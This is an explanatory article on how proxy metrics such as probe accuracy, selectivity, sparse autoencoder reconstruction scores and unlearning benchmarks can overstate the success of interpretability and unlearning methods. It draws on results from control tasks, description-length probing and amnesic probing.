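# Proxy metrics that made interpretability and unlearning methods look better than they were

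## What is a proxy metric, and how can it rise when the method has not improved?

A proxy metric is an easily measured quantity that people use in place of the thing they want to know, called the target. An exam mark, for instance, is a proxy metric for what a student has learned. Students who have learned more usually get higher marks, but a student can also raise their mark by practising old papers without understanding the subject any better.

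Interpretability and machine unlearning are two fields of AI research that rely heavily on proxy metrics. Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside neural networks, the programs behind today's language models. Developers do not write these programs line by line but design a training process that sets the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Unlearning researchers try to remove chosen knowledge from a network after training. In both fields, the target is a fact about the inside of the network, which researchers can seldom observe, so they grade their methods with scores they can compute.

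### Activations, probes, sparse autoencoders and unlearning

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the network holds a list of numbers for every token, often thousands of numbers long, called its activations. The weights stay the same from one input to the next while the activations change, so researchers study the activations to learn what the network has computed about a particular sentence. Single numbers in the list are hard to interpret. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) describes a neuron (the unit that produces one such number) that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons and spreads each feature over many of them.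 A feature is a property that the network represents, such as "this text is in Korean".

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. To probe for part of speech, for example, they take sentences in which people have marked every word as a noun, a verb and so on, run the sentences through the language model and record the activations at one layer. They train the probe on part of this data and test it on the rest, leaving the language model unchanged. If the probe is accurate, they usually conclude that the activations carry information about parts of speech. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) compares probing to the way neuroscientists train classifiers on recordings of brain activity to tell which stimulus a person has received.

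Unlike a probe, which can find only what somebody thought to label, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a separate two-layer network. For each token, the encoder turns the model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder approximately rebuilds the activations from the rest. Researchers call the entries in this list latents. They train the SAE to rebuild the activations accurately with few latents active, hoping that each latent will come to match one feature. Anthropic trained SAEs on its model Claude 3 Sonnet and found a latent for "sycophantic praise", which phrases like "a generous and gracious man" activate strongly. People or language models write such descriptions after reading texts on which the latent is active. To grade a description, researchers can give it to another language model and have that model predict where the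 latent will be active in new texts. The model's success rate is the automated explanation score.

Unlearning began with privacy. The European Union's data protection law gives people a right to be forgotten, and a company that has trained a model on someone's data may have to undo the effect. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, distinguish exact unlearning, in which the company retrains the model from scratch without the data, from approximate unlearning, in which it adjusts the existing weights to resemble those that retraining would have produced. Retraining a large model for every request is too expensive, so most of the interest is in approximate unlearning. In AI safety, the goal is usually to remove dangerous knowledge rather than a person's record. In the setup described in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning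 for AI Safety* (2025), the developer supplies examples to forget, and the changed model should show none of that knowledge while performing as before on everything unrelated. A typical benchmark has questions on the forbidden subject, where accuracy should drop, and questions on other subjects, where it should not.

### Why nobody measures the target directly

Grading an SAE directly would require comparing its latents with a list of the model's true features, which nobody has. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, gives this as the reason the field relies on proxy metrics. It isn't even clear what would belong on the list. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by some thirty researchers, that a satisfying formal definition of a feature remains elusive, even though the purpose of an SAE is to find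 features. (They also prefer "latent" for an SAE's units because people already use "feature" for several different ideas.) On a small scale, researchers can generate artificial activations from features they chose themselves and check whether an SAE recovers them. This gives them true features to compare against, but the artificial data may not resemble a language model's activations.

For real models, the substitutes are mostly simple quantities. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists the usual ones: reconstruction error, the distance between the original and rebuilt activations; L0, the average number of latents active on one input; and loss recovered, the share of the model's predictive performance that remains when the rebuilt activations replace the originals.

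Probing has a similar problem, but its target is less clearly defined. A probe's accuracy can be measured, but it is a proxy for some property of the language model. Belinkov (2021) complains in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, that researchers have called this property the "quality", "readability" or "usability" of the information, often without defining these words.

Unlearning aims to remove knowledge from a model. Evaluators can't confirm that a fact is gone by looking it up in the weights. They can question the model, but a model that fails a thousand questions might still answer the next one, or one of the same questions reworded.

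Thudi and colleagues proved a stronger result for a narrower case. Each small training step adjusts the weights using the average over a handful of examples, and different handfuls can produce almost the same adjustment. Training can therefore reach the same weights with or without a given example, so nobody can prove from the finished weights that the example played no part. They compare the model to a Lego castle built from friends' bricks. If two friends lent identical bricks, nobody can tell from the castle whose brick is in the wall. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) therefore proposes checking the procedure instead, with a cryptographic proof that the company trained the model on a dataset without the deleted item.

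Both results concern training examples, not knowledge. A model can know what a deleted document contained because other documents contained it too, so even a perfect proof about the document would not show whether the model still knows the fact. The Lego argument also does not show that knowledge is undetectable in principle. Better interpretability tools may one day make it possible to read facts reliably from the weights, but researchers can currently grade those tools only with proxy metrics.

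### How the score and the target come apart

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Goodhart's law is better known in the wording of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities, which Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, in *Goodhart’s Law*, quote as: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". (Strathern's "target" is the number that people aim at. Everywhere else here the word means the thing that the number stands for.)

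*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a goal G and a proxy M. Someone who cares about G but can see only M keeps whatever has a high M. This happens in the normal course of interpretability and unlearning research, without bad faith. Researchers change a detail of a method, compare the scores, and publish the higher-scoring version, which others build on. This selection can raise the score in four ways while leaving the target unchanged.

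**A version without the property scores nearly as well.** Belinkov imagines a probing experiment that ends with a score of 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Answering requires a control baseline, the score reached by a version that cannot have the property in question. For a probe, this might be the same classifier trained on the activations of a network with random weights, or trained on randomly assigned labels (a control task). Such controls can do surprisingly well. Belinkov reports studies in which a probe could decode a good deal of information even from random features. A random network still passes on some information about which word it received, so a probe can learn that "dog" is usually a noun.

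Suppose a method scores 0.90 on a yes-or-no question, and a control version with nothing to find scores 0.85. The method has added 0.05 out of a possible 0.15, or one third. A reader who saw only the 0.90 would probably compare it with guessing, at 0.50, and credit the method with 0.40 out of a possible 0.50, or four fifths. If a larger probe then raises the score to 0.92 but also raises the control to 0.88, the gain is 0.04 out of a possible 0.12, which is still one third. The score has risen, but the evidence about the language model has not changed.

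This calculation assumes a ceiling of 1.00, which is often too high. If some of the labels are wrong, no method can legitimately reach 1.00. With a ceiling of 0.95, the same gain of 0.05 would be half of the possible improvement. Belinkov describes several ways to estimate a ceiling, including measuring how well people do on the task.

A proxy metric measures something related to the target, not the target itself. Reconstruction error is the clearest example. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out that an SAE could achieve perfect reconstruction by learning to copy its input, which would leave the result as hard to interpret as the original. Researchers require sparsity partly to prevent this, but sparsity can also be achieved in an unhelpful way. Sharkey and colleagues note that an SAE made ever larger and sparser ends up with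 one latent for each data point. It would reconstruct each input from a single active latent, but its latents would only list the inputs. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) says the goal is to find features useful for applications, not to improve the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction for its own sake.

Researchers had reason to trust reconstruction error, because in earlier work SAEs that reconstructed activations better had also done better on tests of interpretability. A proxy is usually adopted because it correlates with the target over the range people have observed. Selection moves methods out of that range, where the correlation may no longer hold. Manheim and Garrabrant call this extremal Goodhart, and their example is a wind gauge whose reading no longer tracks the wind as it did once the wind is stronger than the gauge was designed for. A precise score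 can still be a poor proxy. Chanin observes that an arbitrary function of an SAE's latents could give the same result every time and clearly distinguish between SAEs, yet be unrelated to their quality.

An unlearning benchmark records only what a model answers. A developer could leave the weights untouched and add a filter that blocks every correct answer about the forbidden subject. Accuracy on that subject would collapse and accuracy on other subjects would stay the same, but the model would still contain everything it did before. In the terms of *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), this is suppression, which acts on the output, as opposed to removal, which aims to eliminate the influence of the chosen data on the weights. Most methods are less crude than this filter. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, suppression can act on the input,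 the activations or the output, and even a method that changes the weights may leave knowledge in them that *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) describes as hidden but not removed.

The survey treats suppression as more pragmatic than full erasure, which is hard to guarantee. Suppression may be enough for a company that only wants its chatbot to stop reciting a copyrighted novel. A model that suppresses the information and one that has erased it get the same score on a test of their answers, but the difference matters when someone else can access the weights, because that person can remove the filter.

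**Reporting the best of many noisy tries can raise a score without any improvement in the method.** This can happen even when the metric's only flaw is a little randomness. Manheim and Garrabrant write the proxy as the goal plus noise, M = G + noise. Picking the highest M selects for both high G and lucky noise, so the winner's true quality will on average be lower than its score suggests.

If twenty versions of a method are equally good, each is scored once, and only the best score is reported, that score will on average be almost 1.9 standard deviations of noise above the truth, assuming the noise follows a bell curve. With a hundred versions, it will be about 2.5. If the versions differ, and their true quality follows a bell curve as wide as the noise, then on average half of any version's lead over the average is luck. The less the versions differ, the larger the share of luck. Research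 on SAEs often compares similar versions, and Chanin found that when the benchmarks are run once on a group of similar SAEs, the winner mostly depends on the random seed (the arbitrary number that fixes the random choices in a training run or a test).

Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact metric, but it is also the easiest fault to correct. Researchers can score the winner again on held-out data, which played no part in choosing it, and the luck will not carry over. Held-out data helps much less with the other faults, because an SAE that copies its input will copy new inputs just as well, and a filter that blocks answers will block them on new questions too.

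## Does a probe's high accuracy show that a language model represents grammar?

Researchers have long scored probes by their accuracy on held-out sentences, but high accuracy doesn't by itself show that a language model represents grammar. In the late 2010s, a probe could use a language model's activations to identify the part of speech of about 97% of the words in newspaper text, almost as well as programs built for the job. Many researchers took this as evidence that the models had learned grammar from plain text. Researchers later found that probes scored nearly as well on untrained networks, and that some probes could learn meaningless labels almost as easily as real ones.

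### Probes on frozen networks

In an early example, *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?* (2017), Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues trained networks to translate between pairs of languages such as Arabic and English. They then froze the weights and trained a probe on the networks' activations to predict each word's part of speech. They used the probe's quality as a "proxy" for the quality of the activations, and were not trying to build a better tagger.

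On Arabic text labelled by hand, the probe got 80.3% of the tags right when the translation network treated each word as a single unit, and 93.7% when the network built each word up from its letters. The researchers concluded that letter-based networks learn more about the structure of words. A probe on the first of the network's two layers did better than a probe on the second, although adding the second layer improved the translations. Based on this, they suggested that lower layers represent the structure of words and higher layers focus more on meaning.

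The later dispute centred on ELMo, which Peters, Neumann and colleagues introduced in *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018). ELMo consisted of two language models, one reading forwards and one backwards, each with two LSTM layers. An LSTM processes a sentence one word at a time and carries a running memory. To find out whether ELMo captured basic syntax, Peters and colleagues trained a linear probe, the simplest kind, which computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible tag and picks the tag with the largest sum. They used the Penn Treebank, a collection of Wall Street Journal sentences in which annotators have given every word one of 45 tags. The probe scored 97.3% on ELMo's first layer and 96.8% on its second, while specialised taggers scored between 97.3% and 97.8%. They argued that this was a "direct test" of what the activations contained, because a linear classifier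 adds little capacity of its own. Like Belinkov and his colleagues, they placed syntax in the lower layer and meaning in the higher one.

In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) extended this to seventeen tasks and several models. They stated the usual inference that if a simple probe can predict a property from activations alone, the activations encode that property. For comparison, they used GloVe, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. A linear probe tagged 90.5% of words correctly from GloVe and 97.3% from ELMo.

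One of the tasks Liu and his co-workers used concerned dependency edges, the links between a word and the word it depends on, called its head. In "the dogs chased a cat", the head of "dogs" is "chased" and the head of "a" is "cat". The probe received the activations for two words and predicted whether one was the head of the other. Half of the pairs were real edges, and in the other half a random word replaced the head, so guessing would score 50%. The probe scored 74.1% with GloVe, 89.0% with ELMo's first layer and 88.3% with its second. *What do you learn from context?* (2019) applied the same idea to a broad range of such tasks and compared the models with word-level baselines to separate the contribution of the context from that of the word alone.

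The GloVe score shows that most of the 97% doesn't require context, since a probe that sees only the word already gets nine tags in ten right. But GloVe differs from ELMo both in lacking context and in how it was trained. To learn what ELMo's training had added, researchers needed to compare it with an untrained network that still combined information from the surrounding words.

### How well an untrained network does

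In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) mainly compared training objectives, such as predicting words and translating, using the same architecture and source of text for each. They also probed an LSTM with random weights and included a lookup table that gives each word the tag it has most often in the probe's training data.

The lookup table scored 89.9% on tagging parts of speech. The untrained network scored 93.8%, and the best trained network, a bidirectional language model, scored 97.0%. The untrained network covered more than half of the gap between the lookup table and the best trained network. On a harder task with 1,327 possible tags, which describe how each word combines with its neighbours, the lookup table scored 71.6%, the untrained network 85.4% and the best trained network 93.1%.

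An untrained LSTM's activations carry information about the surrounding words as well as the current one. Although the LSTM has not learned a useful way to combine these words, different combinations still produce different activations. Zhang and Bowman suspected that their probe, which had a hidden layer of 1,000 units and was trained on tens of thousands of labelled sentences, was memorising these combinations together with their tags.

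They tested the suspicion in two ways. First, they trained the probes on only 1% of the labelled sentences, too few for much memorising. The score on the untrained network's first layer fell from 93.8% to 74.5%, below the lookup table's 81.8% on the same reduced data, while the best trained network's score fell only to 94.8%. Second, they trained probes to name a neighbouring word, such as the word two places back, from the activations at the current position. Probes on the untrained network did better at this than probes on any trained network.

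Zhang and Bowman found the outcome reassuring. The trained networks kept less information than the untrained ones about which words were nearby, yet were better for tagging, so their advantage must have come from something other than recalled words. That inference seems right, and it is decent evidence that training gives a network some grammar. The experiment is less reassuring about probe accuracy as a measurement, because the gap between the same trained and untrained networks was about 3 points with all the probe's training data and about 20 points with 1% of it.

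### Control tasks: the same activations with random labels

Testing a probe on an untrained network shows what it can do with activations that contain no learned grammar, but not how much it memorises when it reads from a trained model, which is the case researchers care about. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post by John Hewitt about his work with Percy Liang at Stanford, explains the worry by comparing the model to a camera. Given enough labelled photographs, a neural network can learn to recognise the objects in a camera's pictures, but that doesn't mean the camera has learned to recognise them. Similarly, if a model's activations preserve the whole sentence, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any labelling of it.

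Hewitt and Liang's answer, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), was to keep the trained model and replace the labels. For each word type, or distinct word, they drew one of the 45 tags at random, in proportion to how common the tags are in real text. They gave that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever its role in the sentence. They then trained the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict the new labels, a setup they called a control task.

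The language model cannot have learned the control task, because the labels are assigned at random, independently of its training text. Its activations can at most reveal which word is present, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag separately. Knowing the tag of "dog" doesn't help it predict the tag of "cat". The probe can only guess the tags of words that never appear in its training data, which limits its accuracy.

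Hewitt and Liang then defined selectivity as the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The sentences "The dogs run early" and "The run ended early" show how this works.

| Word | Real part of speech | Random control tag |
|---|---|---|
| the | determiner | verb |
| dogs | noun | adverb |
| run | verb in the first sentence, noun in the second | noun |
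| ended | verb | adverb |
| early | adverb | determiner |

Suppose one probe memorises a single tag for each word. On the control task it gets all eight words right, because each word always has the same random tag. On the real task it gets seven right, because "run" has two tags and the probe can store only one. Its real-task accuracy of 87.5% might look good, but its selectivity is 87.5 − 100 = −12.5 points.

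Now suppose another probe can read a part-of-speech signal in the activations but cannot identify individual words. It gets all eight real tags right. On the control task it must give the same answer for every noun, so it cannot be right about both "dogs" (control tag adverb) and "run" (control tag noun), and it has the same problem with the verbs. It gets six out of eight, so its selectivity is 100 − 75 = 25 points. Its control score is as high as 75% only because the example is so small that "the" and "early" are the only words of their kind. In a real vocabulary, thousands of nouns would have random control tags, and knowing that a word is a noun would help very little in predicting its tag.

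Dependency edges needed a different control. The probe has to choose a word's head from all the words in the sentence, and a fixed random position such as "word 12" would make no sense in a sentence of five words. Hewitt and Liang instead randomly assigned each word type one of three rules. The word always attaches to itself, always to the first word of the sentence, or always to the last. If "dogs" was assigned the third rule, the correct answer for it in "The dogs run early" would be "early". Hewitt and Liang's accuracies are not comparable with those of Liu and his co-workers, who had asked a yes-or-no question about pairs of words.

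### What the control tasks found in ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tested linear probes and multilayer probes, which have one or two hidden layers between the activations and the answer. Hidden layers let a probe combine activations in more complicated ways, and each of theirs had 1,000 units, in line with common practice. They also probed an untrained network, an LSTM with random weights running on top of ELMo's own word vectors. The table gives their part-of-speech results in per cent. For ELMo's second layer and the untrained network, the control accuracy is the difference between the other two figures.

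| Activations | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, first layer | two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| ELMo, second layer | linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| ELMo, second layer | one hidden layer | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |
| Untrained network | linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
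| Untrained network | one hidden layer | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |

On ELMo's first layer, the probe with one hidden layer beat the linear probe by only 0.1 points on real parts of speech, and it also learned 92.8% of the random tags. A probe that can memorise that much could easily have gained those 0.1 points without any help from ELMo's grammar. The linear probe learned fewer of the random tags, but still got 71.2% of them right. Peters and his colleagues had called their linear probe a direct test because it added so little capacity, but the control task shows that it was less direct than they thought.

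The figures were worse for dependency edges. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of the linear probe for this task, scored 89.0% on real edges and 82.4% on the control, a selectivity of 6.6. The probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on real edges and 93.0% on the control, so it learned arbitrary rules slightly better than English syntax.

#### Which kinds of regularisation helped

Researchers already knew that a probe should not be too powerful, and most limited theirs through regularisation, which keeps a classifier from fitting its training data too closely. The most popular method for probes was dropout, which switches off a random share of the units at each training step so that the classifier cannot depend on any one of them. Hewitt and Liang found that dropout did not reliably make multilayer probes more selective. On parts of speech, 40% dropout lowered selectivity from 4.5 to 4.1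 for the probe with one hidden layer and from 4.2 to 3.4 for the probe with two. Accuracy on the real task rose slightly in both cases, but accuracy on the control task rose more.

Regularisation is usually used to close the gap between a classifier's score on its training data and its score on new data, but Hewitt and Liang point out that this is not enough to make a probe selective. This is probably because memorising word labels doesn't create such a gap. The word "run" has the same random tag in the training and test sentences, so a probe that has memorised the tag does well on both. The effect of regularisation did vary with the task, and for the bilinear probe on dependency edges, dropout raised selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7.

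Shrinking the probe worked much better. When they cut the one-hidden-layer probe from 1,000 hidden units to 10, it still scored 97.2% on parts of speech, but its control accuracy dropped from 92.8% to 80.6%, so selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6. Probes with hundreds of hidden units were evidently far larger than the task required. Giving the probe fewer training sentences also helped with parts of speech, for the reason that Zhang and Bowman's experiment suggests: a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than thousands of separate word labels. On dependency edges, using fewer sentences lowered accuracy too much, but weight decay, a penalty on large weights, helped. It raised the one-hidden-layer probe's selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2 and lowered its accuracy from 92.3% to 90.5%. Stopping the training early had little effect on parts of speech and some on dependency edges. None of the successful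 methods worked across a broad range of settings, so a researcher who wanted a selective multilayer probe had to search for settings that produced one.

Hewitt and Liang stop short of recommending that researchers always use linear probes. After they tuned every probe for selectivity, the best multilayer probe still found more dependency edges than the bilinear one (92.8% versus 91.0%). They take this as a sign that ELMo held some information about sentence structure that a bilinear probe could not extract.

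Hewitt and Liang also trained ten linear probes and ten multilayer probes with one hidden layer to label parts of speech, and compared their mistakes. The multilayer probes were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases like "rental equipment", but the linear probes were better at names. In "Environmental Systems Co.", for example, the multilayer probes often labelled "Systems" as a plural name, while the Treebank labels it as singular. They guess that the more powerful probe picks up two separate signals, one that the word is a name and one that it ends like a plural, and combines them into a distinction that ELMo may not make. If so, some of the distinctions in a multilayer probe's output come from the probe rather than the model.

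#### Which layer of ELMo was better at grammar?

Three groups, including Peters and his colleagues, had found that part-of-speech probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second. Hewitt and Liang found the same with a linear probe, which was 97.2% accurate on the first layer and 96.6% on the second. But its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0 on the first. A probe with one hidden layer showed the same reversal.

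They suggest that a probe on the first layer may score higher because it recognises more words, even if the second layer represents parts of speech just as well or better. The first layer is closer to the input, so its activations make it easier to tell which word is present, which helps a probe guess the part of speech. The comparison with the untrained network supports this explanation. The one-hidden-layer probe was marginally more accurate on the untrained network (97.1%) than on ELMo's second layer (97.0%), but it could also learn more of the random tags there (95.5%, compared with 88.2%). The probe on ELMo had less access to word identity, so it must have been getting its accuracy from something else, probably learned grammar, even though the accuracies alone would suggest that ELMo's training had added nothing.

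The evidence on dependency edges is weaker than the paper suggests. Hewitt and Liang write that the second layer had higher selectivity across all their probes and both tasks, but they report a selectivity of 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second for the bilinear probe, which was also 5.2 points more accurate on the first. Only the one-hidden-layer probe showed a reversal on this task, with a selectivity of −1.0 on the first layer and 1.4 on the second. The result on parts of speech does not overturn the older view. Hewitt writes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes* that it is consistent with his explanation but "merely reopens the question" of which layer represents parts of speech better.

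### What selectivity establishes and what it leaves open

If a probe has high accuracy and high selectivity, that rules out the explanation that it recognised the words and memorised their tags. On ELMo, a linear probe that Hewitt and Liang restricted further scored 97.0% on real parts of speech and 64.0% on random ones. When a bilinear probe had to find dependency edges, ELMo's trained layers beat the untrained network by 4.6 to 9.8 points. Together with Zhang and Bowman's results, this makes a fairly good case that ELMo's activations carried grammatical information that came from training. Low selectivity leaves the question open, because the probe could have reached its score by memorising.

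Later descriptions sometimes overstate what high selectivity shows. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says it indicates that a probe succeeds because the activations genuinely encode the property, but a control task tests only for the shortcut its designers had in mind. For example, the probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether copying activations from a model's written reasoning into another run will let the model solve a task. Copying succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting their position in the text. A control task that gives each word a random label would not have caught this. The paper instead gives each position a random label, and in a further control it shuffles the real labels among activations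 from the same position. The probes still did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Selectivity, a probe's accuracy on real part-of-speech tags minus its accuracy on random ones, does not measure how much of the accuracy is due to grammar. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. This does not mean that 26 points came from grammar and the other 71.2 from memorising, because real tags are much easier to memorise than random ones. Zhang and Bowman's lookup table got 89.9% of the real tags right using only each word's usual tag. Selectivity also depends heavily on the probe. On the same ELMo layer, the selectivity of Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech probes ranged from 3.4 to 33.0, depending on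 their size and training. A researcher could therefore report a higher selectivity by shrinking the probe, without changing the language model.

Control tasks have become a routine part of probing, though they have critics. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one for part-of-speech data by assigning each word a random tag and relabelling the text. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that one type of probe scored 74.5% on random tags, and questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for such a high score.

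Hewitt's post cautions that even a selective probe can show only a little. Researchers usually start from the broad hypothesis that a model has developed a notion of a grammatical property, such as part of speech, and encodes it because this helps the model predict text. Since they cannot easily test that, they test the narrower claim that a particular family of probes, trained in a particular way on a particular dataset, can predict the property on new examples better from the activations than from a baseline. Control tasks strengthen the evidence for the narrower claim, but they don't test whether the model uses the information. A probe only reads the activations, so testing that takes an experiment that changes them.

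## Does a probe's score show that the model uses the information?

A probe can extract information that the model doesn't use. In 2020, after control tasks had cast doubt on probe accuracy, some researchers looked for a better way to score probes. Others changed the training data or the activations to test whether models needed the information that probes had extracted.

### The case for the most accurate probe

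Hewitt and Liang had treated a probe's ability to memorise as a problem. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers should always choose the most accurate probe, however complex. They define the goal of probing as measuring mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about a label. In their English data, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. Their best probe on the activations of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, left 0.23 bits, so the activations contain at least 3.38 bits of information about it. A worse probe would leave more uncertainty and underestimate the information by more, so the best probe gives the closest estimate.

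Under this definition, BERT's activations hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, just as an encrypted letter holds as much as the original. BERT computes its activations from the sentence by a fixed procedure, which cannot add information about the tags. It also loses none as long as different sentences never produce identical activations, which is practically certain. The same reasoning applies to an untrained network. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that, on their definition, looking for syntax in activations is "nonsensical".

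"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" proposes control functions as a baseline. A control function removes information from the activations without changing the labels, for example by replacing each word's activations with a fixed vector for that word, which discards the context. The gain is the information about the label in the original activations minus the information about it that remains after the control function is applied. With fixed fastText vectors, BERT's gain for English parts of speech was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total uncertainty. BERT's activations carried more information than the fastText vectors in only five of eleven languages on this task. On labelling the grammatical relation between two words, which depends more on context, they carried more in all eleven, but by 12% at most.

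In theory the gain cannot be negative, yet several of the estimates were. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to limited training data, so their estimates also depend on how easily a probe can learn from the activations. They call this "ease of extraction" and leave it to others to define. Their alternative to control tasks randomises the activations instead of the labels, but according to *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), the two controls are equivalent.

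### Counting the bits needed to send the labels

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a way to measure how easily a probe can extract labels from a model's activations. In this setup, a sender has both the activations and the labels, and a receiver has only the activations. The score is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels.

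In the online code, the sender and receiver agree in advance on a probe and on how to train it. The sender transmits the first block of labels without using the probe, which takes log₂K bits per label if there are K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability p takes −log₂p bits, so a label the probe predicts confidently and correctly takes almost no bits. They retrain the probe on everything sent so far and repeat the process until no labels remain.

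Suppose there are 800 words and four possible tags, so that each label costs 2 bits without a probe. The figures below are invented.

| Words | Bits per real tag | Total for real tags | Bits per random tag | Total for random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 2 | 200 | 2 | 200 |
| 101–200 | 0.5 | 50 | 1.5 | 150 |
| 201–400 | 0.25 | 50 | 1 | 200 |
| 401–800 | 0.25 | 100 | 0.5 | 200 |
| All | | 400 | | 750 |

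A probe trained on all 800 words might be equally accurate on both sets of tags. The random tags still take nearly twice as many bits to encode, because the probe needed more examples before it could predict them.

Voita and Titov reran Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo. On the word vectors below ELMo's first LSTM layer, a large probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the online code took 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Accuracy put the two tasks in the wrong order in eight of ten probe settings, and code length in none. Code length also showed the effect of training more clearly. In a second experiment, accuracy was 97.8% on the first layer of a trained ELMo and 95.7% on that of a partly randomised copy, while the code for the copy was about 50% longer.

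For parts of speech, ELMo's first layer gives a shorter code than its second (96 kilobits against 115), although the second had scored better on Hewitt and Liang's selectivity measure. Random tags also had shorter codes from the first layer (515 kilobits against 717), so the ease of recognising words may still account for some of its lead. Belinkov notes that code length, like accuracy, depends on the probe and the dataset. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends weighing a probe's accuracy against its complexity, since researchers can game either one alone. None of these measures shows whether the model uses the information, although Belinkov's review cites one study in which models tended to rely on properties with short codes.

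### A property can be readable without being useful

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by training networks on data in which a property could not help with the task. The task was natural language inference, in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For a control dataset, they kept the 69,652 of 392,702 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help the network choose an answer. They trained a second network on an ordinary sample of the same size, then trained probes on both networks to tell past from present tense in new sentences.

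The probes scored about the same whether a property had been useless in training or had varied. For one type of LSTM network, the probe identified tense 82.8% of the time in the first case and 82.9% in the second, where guessing would score 50%. The scores were 78.8% and 79.5% for whether the subject was singular, and 75.5% and 76.1% for whether the object was. Memorised words cannot explain this, because the words that revealed the answer in the probe's test data never appeared in its training data.

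Much of the information came from the pretrained GloVe word vectors that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started a network of this type from random vectors and trained it on the full data, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But even networks that started from random vectors encoded tense to about the same extent whether or not it had varied in training. In an artificial task, networks had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. Probes detected the "c" with accuracy well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the answer. Smaller networks retained less of this information, which suggests that networks with spare capacity keep details they don't need.

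These experiments show that a probe can find a property even if training does not reward it, but they do not show that a network trained on ordinary text ignores tense.

### Removing the property

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested what BERT relies on by removing a property from its activations and measuring how much worse it became at predicting words. They trained a linear probe for the property, deleted the directions the probe used, and repeated this on the remaining activations until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. Because deleting any directions can worsen predictions, they also deleted the same number of random directions as a control.

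Before any deletion, BERT identified about 94% of the words. This figure is high because the input contained the words themselves. All figures below are percentages, except the number of directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the commonest label | Directions deleted | Word accuracy, random deletion | Word accuracy, property deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
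| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity type | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

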